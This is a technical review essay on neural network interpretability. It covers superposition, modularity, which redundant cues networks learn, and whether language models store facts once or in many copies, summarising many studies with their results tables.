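Two units can hold three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later unit takes a weighted sum of the two units along that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. When only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the three sums are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two are both active with a strength of 1, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, so each appears at half its true strength. Packing features this way works well only if they are rarely active together.

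Elhage, Hume and colleagues made the idea widely known in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small ReLU networks on artificial data and found that the networks stored more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely active.

Redundancy in the world should reduce the pressure for superposition, since a network that stores a gear's speed once doesn't need room for a separate estimate from each patch. Some pressure remains if the world still contains more useful quantities than the network has units. Testing larger networks could help distinguish the two explanations of mixing, because adding units should reduce superposition, while mixing caused by a missing corner should remain at any network size.

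A unit can also seem to carry a mixture because researchers haven't measured the variable it carries. Dorrell and colleagues simulated a network that tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit followed only one object. When they analysed the network using just two of the objects, the units that followed the third appeared to respond to both.

### Noise and sparsity in training

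Noise inside a network can also favour separate units. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on a task with four inputs and four outputs. Each output was a different nonlinear function of one input, so a network could either process the inputs in separate channels or mix them and separate them later.

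During training, each unit received random noise with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the unit's activity. With α = 0, the variance was the same for every unit, and the networks became no more modular than without noise. With α = 1 or 2, the variance increased with activity, and the hidden units formed four groups, one for each input. Stronger noise made the groups more distinct but the predictions less accurate.

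The exponent matters because of how noise reaches the next layer. A unit's noise adds an expected squared error of

σ² × (sum of its squared outgoing weights) × |h|^α.

When α = 0, the total over all units is just a penalty on squared weights, and rotating the units doesn't change it. When α is larger, the total also depends on each unit's own activity, so rotation can change it. When Qian and colleagues used this expression directly as a penalty, without any noise, the four groups appeared again, but they did not appear with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, became less modular than those with ReLUs.

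The network separated the variables that the task required, even when these weren't the variables in the input. In one version, two of the functions took inputs that had been rotated into each other by 45 degrees. The network combined those two inputs in its first layer, then kept four separate channels. When the task rotated two of the outputs instead, the network mixed channels only in its last layer.

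This method needs a lot of data. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs examples that lie close together in every dimension. Qian and colleagues estimate that D inputs require on the order of D × mᴰ examples, where m is the number needed for one input. If m is 10, this comes to about 40,000 examples for four inputs and 800 million for eight. The amount of data needed also grew exponentially with D in their experiments. Training may therefore not find a modular network even when it is the most efficient solution.

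*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) tested penalties that encourage a network to use fewer connections. The networks had three hidden layers of 300 ReLUs. Each received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once. To find out what each weight contributed, the researchers set it to zero and measured the change in each of the five answers. They gave each layer a score that is high when each of its important weights matters for only one calculation.

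| Strength of penalty on absolute weights | Median score of the deepest hidden layer's weights after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 |
| 1 | 0.481 |
| 5 | 0.883 |
| 10 | 0.874 |

Each median comes from 30 networks. The weights into the first hidden layer remained much less specialised, so the calculations still shared their early processing. At the same strength, a penalty on squared weights led to less specialisation in the deeper layers than a penalty on absolute weights. The absolute penalty can push a weight to zero, while the squared penalty mostly just shrinks it.

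The study measures how weights divide between tasks, not whether units carry single variables. Three of the five calculations need both a and b, so a part of the network that serves only one calculation can still be full of mixed units. Shi and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear version and found that strongly correlated features make it harder for the sparsity penalty to settle on a stable set of connections. Redundant inputs could therefore weaken the effect of sparsity.

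### Many tasks at once

Solving many tasks can force a network to represent the variables behind them, even without a penalty. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a theorem about a network that receives a series of noisy measurements of a hidden point, whose coordinates might be a gear's speed and temperature. Each measurement reaches the network through a fixed, possibly nonlinear transformation that loses no information. The network must decide which side of each of several straight boundaries the point lies on.

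The theorem assumes that the network gives the correct probability for every answer. These probabilities reveal distances. If the noise in each measurement has standard deviation σ, then after t observations the distance from the best estimate of the point to a boundary is

(σ/√t) × Φ⁻¹(probability of "yes"),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ/√t is 0.1, a probability of 84% means that the estimate lies 0.1 beyond the boundary, and 98% means about 0.2. With two variables, the distances to two boundaries that cross are enough to locate the estimate. With D variables, the network needs at least D questions, and their boundaries must between them cover all D dimensions. If every question were about speed plus temperature, the answers would never reveal either one.

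The proof depends on noise, because without it the correct probabilities would be 0 or 1, which give no information about distance. If the network's output function is S-shaped, as is common, a weighted sum of its units can approximately recover the estimate. With many randomly placed boundaries, the directions for the different variables also become perpendicular. Vafidis and colleagues call this a disentangled representation.

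In one experiment, networks were trained on questions about two variables, and a linear readout was then fitted using data from three quarters of the range. In the remaining quarter, the readout still explained 96% of the variation in the true values. In tests with more variables, networks did badly when they had fewer questions than variables and improved once they had at least as many. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did almost perfectly once the number of questions matched the number of variables.

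Individual units still responded to both variables, in both the transformers and the recurrent ReLU networks. This is compatible with the range condition, even though the data included every extreme combination, because the networks were trained only to answer correctly, with no penalty on activity. The theorem also does not single out speed and temperature, because questions with randomly angled boundaries give no reason to prefer them to a rotated pair. It therefore supports convergence only up to a rotation.

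### Modules that single units hide

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separation among directions instead of units. They searched for two subspaces (groups of directions), each supporting one function and not the other. The first version of the search could only regroup existing units, the second could also rotate them, and the third could apply any reasonably well-behaved invertible linear map.

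Their clearest test used recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. They removed one subspace at a time and checked whether this damaged one task but spared the other. They also tested image and language models, but without removing any subspaces. In the image model Swin-Base, they checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in the "style" subspace shared its style, and whether its nearest neighbours in the "content" subspace shared its content. They ran the same check for grammar and meaning in the language model GPT-2 XL.

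| Network and function | Individual units | After rotation | After a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with softplus units, two tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Recurrent network with tanh units, two tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 XL, grammar | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL, meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Swin-Base, style | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base, content | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

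In the first four rows, 0 means no separation. The Swin-Base figures are ratios, so for them 1 means no separation. Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU whose output is always positive, while tanh can be negative. Only the softplus network had clear separation between individual units, as we would expect if non-negative activity promotes it.

Mixed units are weak evidence against modularity in a broader sense. Saha and colleagues point out that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every unit while leaving each in its own subspace. Superposition concerns how features share space, so finding it doesn't settle whether a network's computations are separable either.

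The separation was not always complete. In another recurrent network, which judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, removing the motion subspace cut motion accuracy from 87% to 51% but left colour accuracy at 84%. Removing the colour subspace had the opposite effect. But removing everything outside these two subspaces lowered both accuracies to about 72%, so the two judgements also relied on shared information. In ResNet image models, even a general linear map separated style from content only weakly.

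The search also depends on which two functions the researchers choose to separate, since they train it with examples of both. Saha and colleagues report control experiments meant to show that the maps reveal existing structure rather than create it. Even so, each subspace may hold many variables, so a style subspace can still mix colour with texture.

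## When several inputs carry the same information, which ones does a network use?

A network can estimate a gear's speed from any patch of the metal. It could use one patch and ignore the rest, or combine them all. So two networks could give much the same answer while depending on different parts of the picture. Here a cue is any part or property of the input from which a network could work out the answer.

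### Copies of one input

Suppose a linear model has n inputs, each an exact copy of a quantity s, and must output s. Its output is w₁s + ... + wₙs, which equals s whenever the weights add up to 1. With four copies, the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) give identical predictions.

A penalty on squared weights favors spreading the weight equally across the copies. If four copies share a total weight of 1, the squares add up to 1 when the model uses only one copy and to 0.25 when it uses all four equally. With n copies, the sum is lowest when each has weight 1/n. A penalty on absolute weights doesn't favor any split over another unless some weights are negative, because the absolute values otherwise always add up to 1.

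Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the error. Exact copies of an input always receive the same change, so the weights on n copies stay equal if they start at zero, and each ends at 1/n. If four weights start at 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2, each gains 0.2 and they end at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. Training preserves the differences between the weights, so their final values depend on the random start, but it doesn't shift weight from one copy to another.

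The scale of the inputs also affects which ones the network uses. If one of the four inputs is 2s instead of s, gradient descent from zero gives that input a weight of 2/7 and the others 1/7 each, so the larger input supplies 4/7 of the output. Under a penalty on absolute weights, different ways of splitting the weight are no longer equally good, and the best model uses only the larger input.

With exact copies, reading more than one adds no information. Independent noise changes this. If each input is s plus noise of variance σ², the average of n inputs has noise of variance σ²/n. For any weights, the expected squared error is

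(1 − Σwᵢ)² Var(s) + σ² Σwᵢ².

The second term is the squared-weight penalty again, with strength σ², so noise makes equal weights the best choice even without a penalty. If s and the noise each have variance 1, the best model with one input has an error of 0.5, and the best model with four has an error of 0.2. The error falls this much only if the noise in different inputs is independent. Four patches of a photograph blurred by the same camera shake are little better than one.

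### When the random start decides

Neural networks can behave very differently from the linear model. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied data in which any one of several cues is enough to identify a class. A car, for example, can be recognised from its wheels, headlights or windows. They call an image multi-view if it shows all of these cues, as most photographs of cars do, and single-view if it lacks some of them, as when a car faces the camera and hides its wheels.

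Their simplest example has two classes with two cues each. 80% of images contain both cues for the correct class, 10% contain only the first, and 10% contain only the second. Every image also contains a faint trace (strength 0.1) of one cue for the wrong class. A network trained on these images quickly learns one cue per class, which is enough to classify 90% of them correctly. Images it already classifies confidently hardly affect its weights, and too few others remain for it to learn the second cue. Instead, it memorises the remaining images by their random noise. It then classifies every training image correctly, but only 90% of new ones.

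Copies of a cue share the weight in the linear model, but in the theory's nonlinear network, a small random difference at the start determines which cue the network relies on. The theory uses a smoothed ReLU whose output for small inputs rises as a power of the input, typically the fourth. With the fourth power, a unit's alignment with a cue grows at a rate proportional to the cube of its current value. If two equally strong cues start with alignments of 1.1 and 1, the second grows only about 2.4 times while the first grows a hundredfold. The network can then classify most images correctly from the first cue, so the signal that would have trained the second fades.

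The full theorem is about a two-layer network classifying images into many classes. Each class has two cues in perpendicular directions, scattered over a few patches of a mostly noisy image. A small fraction μ of images are single-view. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that gradient descent from small random weights almost always reaches perfect training accuracy, with an error on new images between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. The network learns only one cue for nearly every class, so it fails on about half of the single-view images. Even if the two cues differ somewhat in strength, either one can be the cue the network learns.

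The theory also explains why an ensemble, which averages the outputs of separately trained networks, is more accurate than a single network. Suppose an image contains only the second cue for its class and a faint trace of a cue for another class. About half of the networks have learned the second cue and respond strongly to it. The others respond at most weakly to the faint trace, so the average favors the correct class. With enough networks, the ensemble's error is at most 0.001μ, according to the theorem.

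A single network can learn all the cues if it trains on the ensemble's outputs instead of the correct labels, a method called distillation. The ensemble's output for a car includes a small probability for "cat" if the headlights look slightly like a cat's eyes. To reproduce that probability, the new network has to learn cues it doesn't need to name the class.

Allen-Zhu and Li compared these methods on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. The results below are for one of their image networks.

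| What made the predictions | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| One network | 76.4% |
| Ten separately trained networks, averaged | 81.1% |
| Ten networks trained together as a single sum | 73.2% |
| One network distilled from the ensemble | 79.0% |
| Ten distilled networks, averaged | 80.4% |

Ten networks trained together did worse than one, so the gain from averaging doesn't come from size. Averaging helped distilled networks much less, as expected if each had already learned most of the cues. Averaging didn't help at all on random Gaussian inputs, which have no multi-view structure.

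These accuracies fit the theory but don't show which cues each network used. Maps of the image regions that most influenced ten networks provide more direct evidence, since they highlighted different parts of the same cars. In another test, Allen-Zhu and Li trained new networks on the output of a middle layer of an existing one. Keeping only 8 of that layer's 64 channels lowered the accuracy of single networks from 79.1% to 76.9%, and that of ensembles from 82.6% to 82.2%. So the channels were highly redundant, although the test doesn't prove that ordinary networks use a random subset of them.

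### When one cue is easier

Real cues are seldom equally easy to learn. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on pictures in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. After training, a linear readout recovered colour much better than shape when those were the two cues, and shape much better than texture when those were. In some layers, it recovered the less favoured cue less well than it had before training. The favoured cue was always the one that the readout could recover more easily from the untrained network, so the preference was partly built in.

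Networks can rely more on a cue that is easier to compute than on one that is more accurate. In a test with strings of bits, the easier cue needed only a weighted sum and the harder one needed an exclusive or. The harder cue matched the label 90% of the time, but networks relied more on the easier one even when it matched only 80% of the time.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme version of this. They counted a cue as simpler if the boundary between the classes needs fewer straight pieces. A single cut separated the classes on their simple cue, while the classes alternated in several bands on their complex cues. Networks given one simple cue and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, used only the simple one, and scrambling all the others left the networks' classifications unchanged. The networks could learn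 the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

The same happened with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. Four kinds of image network relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when it had to. Ensembles also ignored the complex cues, because every member relied on the same simple cue. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field had no general definition of a feature.

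The two lines of work make different predictions about whether networks will agree. If the cues are about equally easy to learn, the one a network uses depends on its random initialization, so networks differ. If one cue is clearly easier, they all use it. That agreement comes from a shared bias toward easier cues, so it could disappear if the networks were trained differently.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training method affects the choice. It compares gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradient, so that a weight with a small gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. For linear classifiers, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, whereas Adam tends towards the one with the smallest maximum weight. With the inputs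 2s, s, s and s, Adam's solution has four equal weights, so the larger input supplies 40% of the output, compared with 57% under gradient descent.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that when a small ReLU network has two informative inputs, gradient descent trains it to use only one of them, while a simplified version of Adam trains it to use both. They also trained networks on the images of digits and vehicles, with the digit now matching the label only 95% of the time. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy across the groups of test images.

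| Test | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit replaced by a black area | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Adam reduced the reliance on the digit, but much of it remained. The last row shows that a network can hold information about a cue that its output barely uses. Both networks had learned a good deal about the vehicles, and retraining a single layer was enough to make their outputs use it.

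Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, designed a training method to make networks learn the half of such images that they otherwise ignore. The method acts on the directions in which a network's layers amplify their input most, and networks from later rounds of training held more information about the vehicles in that half. Related attempts to make language models in an ensemble learn different things did no better than training them from different random starts.

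### What more data changes

The amount of data also affects which cue wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where its predictions are poor. If a model takes L bits to describe and wastes an average of D bits per label compared with perfect probabilities, the cost that matters for N examples is

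L + N × D.

Suppose a model that uses colour takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per label, while one that uses shape takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.05 extra. Colour gives the shorter total description below 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples, and shape does above that.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits with three cues: the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark. They varied how reliable the colour and shape were and how many watermark patterns the network had to memorise. The training-set sizes at which networks switched cues correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory compares models that each use a single cue. The researchers also estimated L from how quickly a network learned each cue in isolation. The result is therefore good evidence that networks trade ease of learning against accuracy, but it doesn't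 explain what makes a cue easy to learn.

If two cues predict the label equally well, D in the formula is the same for both, so no amount of data gives the learner a reason to switch to the harder one. Economy is supposed to make a learner store shared information once, but it also gives the learner a reason to read that information from only one cue.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one visual cue at a time and found that convolutional networks, a common type of image network, relied mainly on local shape. Researchers had widely believed that these networks prefer texture to shape, based on tests with images whose shape and texture pointed to different classes. In such tests, a network that gives texture a weight of 0.6 and shape 0.4 would classify by texture every time, even though it uses both. Preferences found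 in one kind of data may also not carry over to another. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

### The same answer from different cues

Redundancy can lead networks to infer the same variable from different inputs. In the example with X1 = (A, B1), X2 = (A, B2) and X3 = (A, B3), one network might read A from X1 and another from X2. Both could have a unit for A, and these units would match perfectly on ordinary data. They would differ only if someone changed A in one observation and not in the others.

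Wheels and headlights both show that something is a car, but each also has details of its own. If one network learns only wheels and another only headlights, each has a feature the other lacks, even though both output "car". In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, such networks make nearly all their mistakes on single-view images, which lack this redundancy.

This is compatible with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which concerns the shared quantity and not how a learner obtains it. It counts against the stronger expectation that learners will also share the intermediate features from which they infer that quantity. How similar whole networks become when their data share more information is a separate empirical question.

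### Tasks that reward reading every cue

If the task is only to report A, and all three observations are always present and exact, one of them is enough. Noise gives the network a reason to combine them, and so does the chance that some will be missing. If one observation is missing at a time, the network needs to be able to read A from at least two of them. If two can be missing, it needs all three. (Whether it then stores the result once or in many hidden units is a further question.)

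A network needs more information to reconstruct its inputs than to predict a label. To reconstruct X1, X2 and X3, it needs B1, B2 and B3 as well as A, so it has to read every observation, although it still needs to get A from only one of them.

*Towards Understanding Why Mask-Reconstruction Pretraining Helps in Downstream Tasks* (Pan, Zhou and Yan, 2022) analyses a task of this kind on Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view data. One network sees an image with random patches hidden and has to reproduce the activity of a second network that sees the whole image. Pan and colleagues prove that the first network learns every cue, while a network trained on labels learns only some. They also prove that each unit responds strongly to at most one cue. The second result supports modularity, but the main version of the theory compares each unit only with its counterpart in the other network, which rules out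 the rotations that would otherwise let a unit mix cues.

In one experiment, an image network first trained to fill in hidden patches reached 78.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while one trained only on labels reached 76.2%. On a smaller collection, the figures were 91.1% and 87.5%. Maps of the image regions that influenced each network often showed the first using several parts of an object while the other used one. The accuracy gain alone is weaker evidence, because filling in patches also gave the first network 300 extra passes through the images.

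Even this task can reward a shortcut if the hidden parts are too easy to guess from their neighbours. In *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied networks that predict an internal representation of the hidden patches, produced by a slowly updated copy of the network. The loss only requires the network's representation of the visible patches to contain enough information to predict that target. If simple interpolation from nearby patches is enough, training does not push the network to represent what the picture shows. Using the shortcut also makes the targets easier to predict, because they come from a copy of the same network.

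Xie and Alanwar hid the same number of patches in different arrangements, then tested how well a linear readout could identify the image's class.

| Arrangement of hidden patches | Accuracy after predicting representations | Accuracy after predicting pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 40.8% | 55.1% |
| Strips one patch tall | 40.3% | 52.9% |
| Four blocks | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| One block | 62.9% | 58.3% |

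Strips cover as much area as blocks and are just as continuous, but every hidden patch in a strip is close to a visible one. Strips gave almost the same result as scattered patches, so the depth of the hidden region seems to be what matters. The gap between scattered patches and blocks shrank from 19 points to 1.5 when a fixed network supplied the targets, which stopped the learner from making them easier. Hiding so much that too little stayed visible nearby also lowered accuracy.

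Similar results came from video. Hiding whole frames worked worst, because the frames before and after show nearly the same picture. In a video of a turning gear, a network could fill in a small hidden patch by copying nearby motion, without computing the rotation speed. It would need the speed, or something equivalent, only when the hidden region was too large for copying to work.

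## Is the information stored once and reused, or kept in many copies?

A language model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris may store the fact in one place for every use or keep separate copies for different uses. Ruthenis's point that many internal processes must be able to read the same facts also supports storing each fact in one place. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* gives the example of a system that plays chess and argues with people. The system can keep a separate model of each activity if the two never affect each other. But an argument during a match may distract the opponent, and losing may affect their mood, so the system has to use what it learns from one activity to update its model of the other. It could even start an argument to win the game. To make such plans, it needs access to every fact, because nobody can predict which ones will matter.

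The need for access is a reason for a common format but not for a single copy, just as a chain of libraries can use one catalogue system and keep the same book in every branch. The need for consistency is a better reason for a single copy, since several copies can contradict each other. This matters most for information that changes while the system runs, such as the opponent's mood. For a fixed fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, training can correct each copy separately whenever it leads to an error, so the copies would agree wherever the training data had tested them.

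### Editing a fact

Researchers can look for copies by changing a fact and checking what else changes. The edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, did not carry over to prompts about Rome. Ruthenis also mentions edits to facts about cheese that did not carry over to particular kinds of cheese.

These failures are weaker evidence for copies than they seem. A network could have a single look-up from the Tower to its city, which it uses for every question about the Tower, and a separate look-up from cities to their landmarks. Editing the Tower's city would then leave the landmarks stored for Rome unchanged. So the result suggests that the network stores the two directions separately, but not that it stores either more than once.

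RippleEdits, a standard set of tests, separates some of these possibilities. It tests other wordings of the edited fact, its logical consequences, and questions that combine it with a second fact (*PropMEND*, 2025). For example, if an edit gives someone a new brother, the model should also list that person as the brother's sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports how three editing methods performed on 100 single edits about well-known subjects.

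| Editing method | Subject reworded | Logical consequences | Combined with a fact about the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 13.1% | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 21.0% | 48.2% |
| SUIT | 100% | 25.7% | 49.7% |

With the two better methods, one edit carried over to every rewording in the test, as we would expect if those rewordings led to the same stored record. Most of the consequences of the edited fact didn't change, so the network probably doesn't compute them from that fact. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still treats the failure to update consequences as an unsolved problem, along with the opposite problem of edits that change unrelated facts. For example, changing an athlete's team should change whatever depends on the team, but not the athlete's nationality.

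Direct edits to the weights may also be a poor way to find out how a model stores what it learns. Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether implanted facts affected answers several logical steps away, held up when challenged directly, and were represented like genuine knowledge, as measured by a linear readout. Direct edits failed to implant facts this deeply. Training the model on many documents consistent with the new fact often succeeded, though not when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world. When it succeeded, the training either changed one record that many processes share or changed many separate records at once.

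### A hundred thousand invented people

Varied documents were also decisive in an experiment where the researchers controlled all of the model's training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. Each person's short biography stated each attribute in one sentence, using one of about 50 templates. The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on everyone's biographies, then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

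| Biographies of each person | Average accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person memorised the text. When it recited a biography, it got the first word of each attribute right more than 99% of the time. But it couldn't use this knowledge to answer questions, even after 540 passes through the data. A model over five times larger did no better after 1,350 passes.

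This is the difference between repeated data and redundant information. Hundreds of passes through one text repeat the employer's name with the same surrounding words, while five varied texts have the employer in common but differ in most other respects. This redundancy made the fact available for a new use, and repetition did not. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same biographies, also treats varied text as crucial.

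To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear readouts on the model's last layer, one just before each attribute in a biography, to predict all six attributes. In the model trained on one biography per person, accuracy for the employer was about 2% until the words immediately before its name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model seemed to predict the employer from the combination of facts stated earlier, such as the person's birth date and university. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the readout recovered all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

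Another test gave the model only a person's name and measured how well a readout could recover the person's attributes. The readout's accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy in answering questions about those attributes. Variety had attached the facts to the name, where any later process could use them. However, both tests locate a fact by its position in the text, not by the weights that store it. They show that many uses of a fact can start from the same place, but they don't show how many copies the network holds.

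The experiment also supports the idea of a common format. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and trained the model on questions about only these people. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Once the model had learned to attach facts to some names, it did the same for others. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

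The employer's city had the lowest accuracy of any attribute. It depends only on the employer, so the most compact way to store it is once for each of the 263 companies instead of once for each of the 100,000 people. The model tended to attach the city to the company when the company came earlier in the text. But answering a question about where someone works then requires two look-ups, from person to company and from company to city, so storing a fact once can make it harder to retrieve.

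### The same fact for different tasks

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether ordinary language models use the same stored fact for different kinds of question. They tested OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, at 105 stages of its training. At each stage, they tested 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

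If all formats draw on one record, a model that can retrieve a fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it has mastered. This prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and in 50.3% for a model with 32 billion parameters. Some failures would occur even with a single record, because Elhelo and colleagues counted a format as mastered once the model reliably retrieved a quarter of the facts in it, and a weakly stored fact might be retrievable in an easy format but not in a hard one. They tested this explanation by checking whether the log-probability of a correct answer was simply a score for the fact plus a score for the format. It also depended on the particular combination of fact and format, which accounted for 23% of the variation by the end of training.

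They also searched four other models for small sets of components needed to recall a given fact in a given format. For the official languages of countries, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. This is good evidence that some components serve one fact in one format. The formats may still share other components, which the search would have missed because it penalised any set that affected other formats.

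The separation was also uneven. Facts a model could generate without being given options usually became available in other formats, but facts it could only select from given options often did not. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they recovered most of the accuracy lost by switching off a format's own components, and they depended more on the components for other formats. Writing out the reasoning seems to give a model access to several partly separate stores.

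### Many units, few quantities

Copies can also occur within a single layer. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) picked units at random from the last layer before the output of an image network and trained a new linear readout on only those units. In ResNet50, where this layer has 2,048 units, a random 20% of them classified CIFAR-10 photographs with accuracy within 5% of the whole layer's. The network could lose any particular unit without much harm, so the information was clearly spread across many units.

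But information can be spread across many units without any unit being a copy of another. Suppose 100 units each hold a different weighted sum of the same ten quantities. Almost any ten of them are enough to recover all ten quantities, although no two units are alike. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues found that a large enough random group of units did about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions along which the layer's activity varies most.

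More demanding tasks need more units. ResNet50 could lose 90% of the layer's units and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but it could lose only 20% of the units to do the same on photographs of 102 kinds of flower. When the researchers narrowed the layer and retrained the network, a much smaller share of the units was dispensable, so the spare capacity had come from the layer's width.

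Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found a stricter kind of copying. They kept a random group of units in the last hidden layer and removed the rest, without retraining. In a network with 512 such units trained on CIFAR-10, about 100 were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. A linear map could also rebuild the whole layer's activity from those 100, apart from small errors that looked like independent noise. So the layer held roughly five copies of the same representation, each spread across a group of about 100 units.

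These copies are useful because averaging them reduces their independent errors. The gap between the error on new images and its lowest value shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of units. But the copies appeared only when the network fitted its training data perfectly and was trained with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. A network trained on the much larger ImageNet did not develop them even with 8,192 units in its last layer. It still misclassified about 8% of the training images, so it had no spare capacity.

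Copies can appear under a penalty on squared weights because the penalty doesn't count units. A single unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 passes on its input at full strength, and its squared weights add up to 2. If four copies have incoming and outgoing weights of ½, each passes on a quarter of the input. Together they have the same effect as the single unit, and their squared weights also add up to 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2. The penalty is the same even though the copies use four times as many weights, so an argument from economy has to specify which quantity the network keeps small.

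Dropout, a common training method that switches off units at random, makes copies useful. Suppose it switches off each unit half the time and doubles the activity of the others to compensate. If one unit holds a feature with a strength of 1, later layers receive either 0 or 2, so the average squared error is 1. If they average four copies, the error falls to 1/4, and the chance of losing the feature completely falls from 1/2 to 1/16. Copies can also form without dropout, as they did in the networks Doimo and colleagues trained.

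### When a later layer makes up for a missing one

Language models can also compensate for damage. When researchers switch off an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, a later layer sometimes changes its output and restores much of what was lost. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this self-repair and reports it even in models trained without dropout.

The paper's toy model shows why an unchanged output does not prove that a backup exists. Suppose an early component contributes x to a sum, where x normally equals a quantity u, and a later component contributes f. With self-repair, f is 0 while the early component works and u when it doesn't, so the total is always u. With erasure, f is always −x, so the total is always 0. Removing the early component leaves the total unchanged in both cases, but only self-repair involves a second source of u.

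Erasure is common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer before it added. They measured the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, and it averaged about −0.2. When they weakened one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction weakened too. Along some directions, the correction cancelled the contribution completely. Removing a layer would make no lasting difference along those directions, even if nothing else in the network held the same information.

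The two families without this pattern, GPT-2 and Phi, both use dropout. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason. This is perhaps plausible, since a layer can't reliably correct a contribution that dropout keeps removing during training. But two families are not much evidence, and they differ from the rest in other ways.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used a stricter test, in which the backup had to produce the right answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for a small set of layers that could still produce "German" when only those layers processed the name. In the other layers, they replaced the activity for Merkel's name with activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates, which would lead to "English".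 In one example, layers 4 and 8 were enough.

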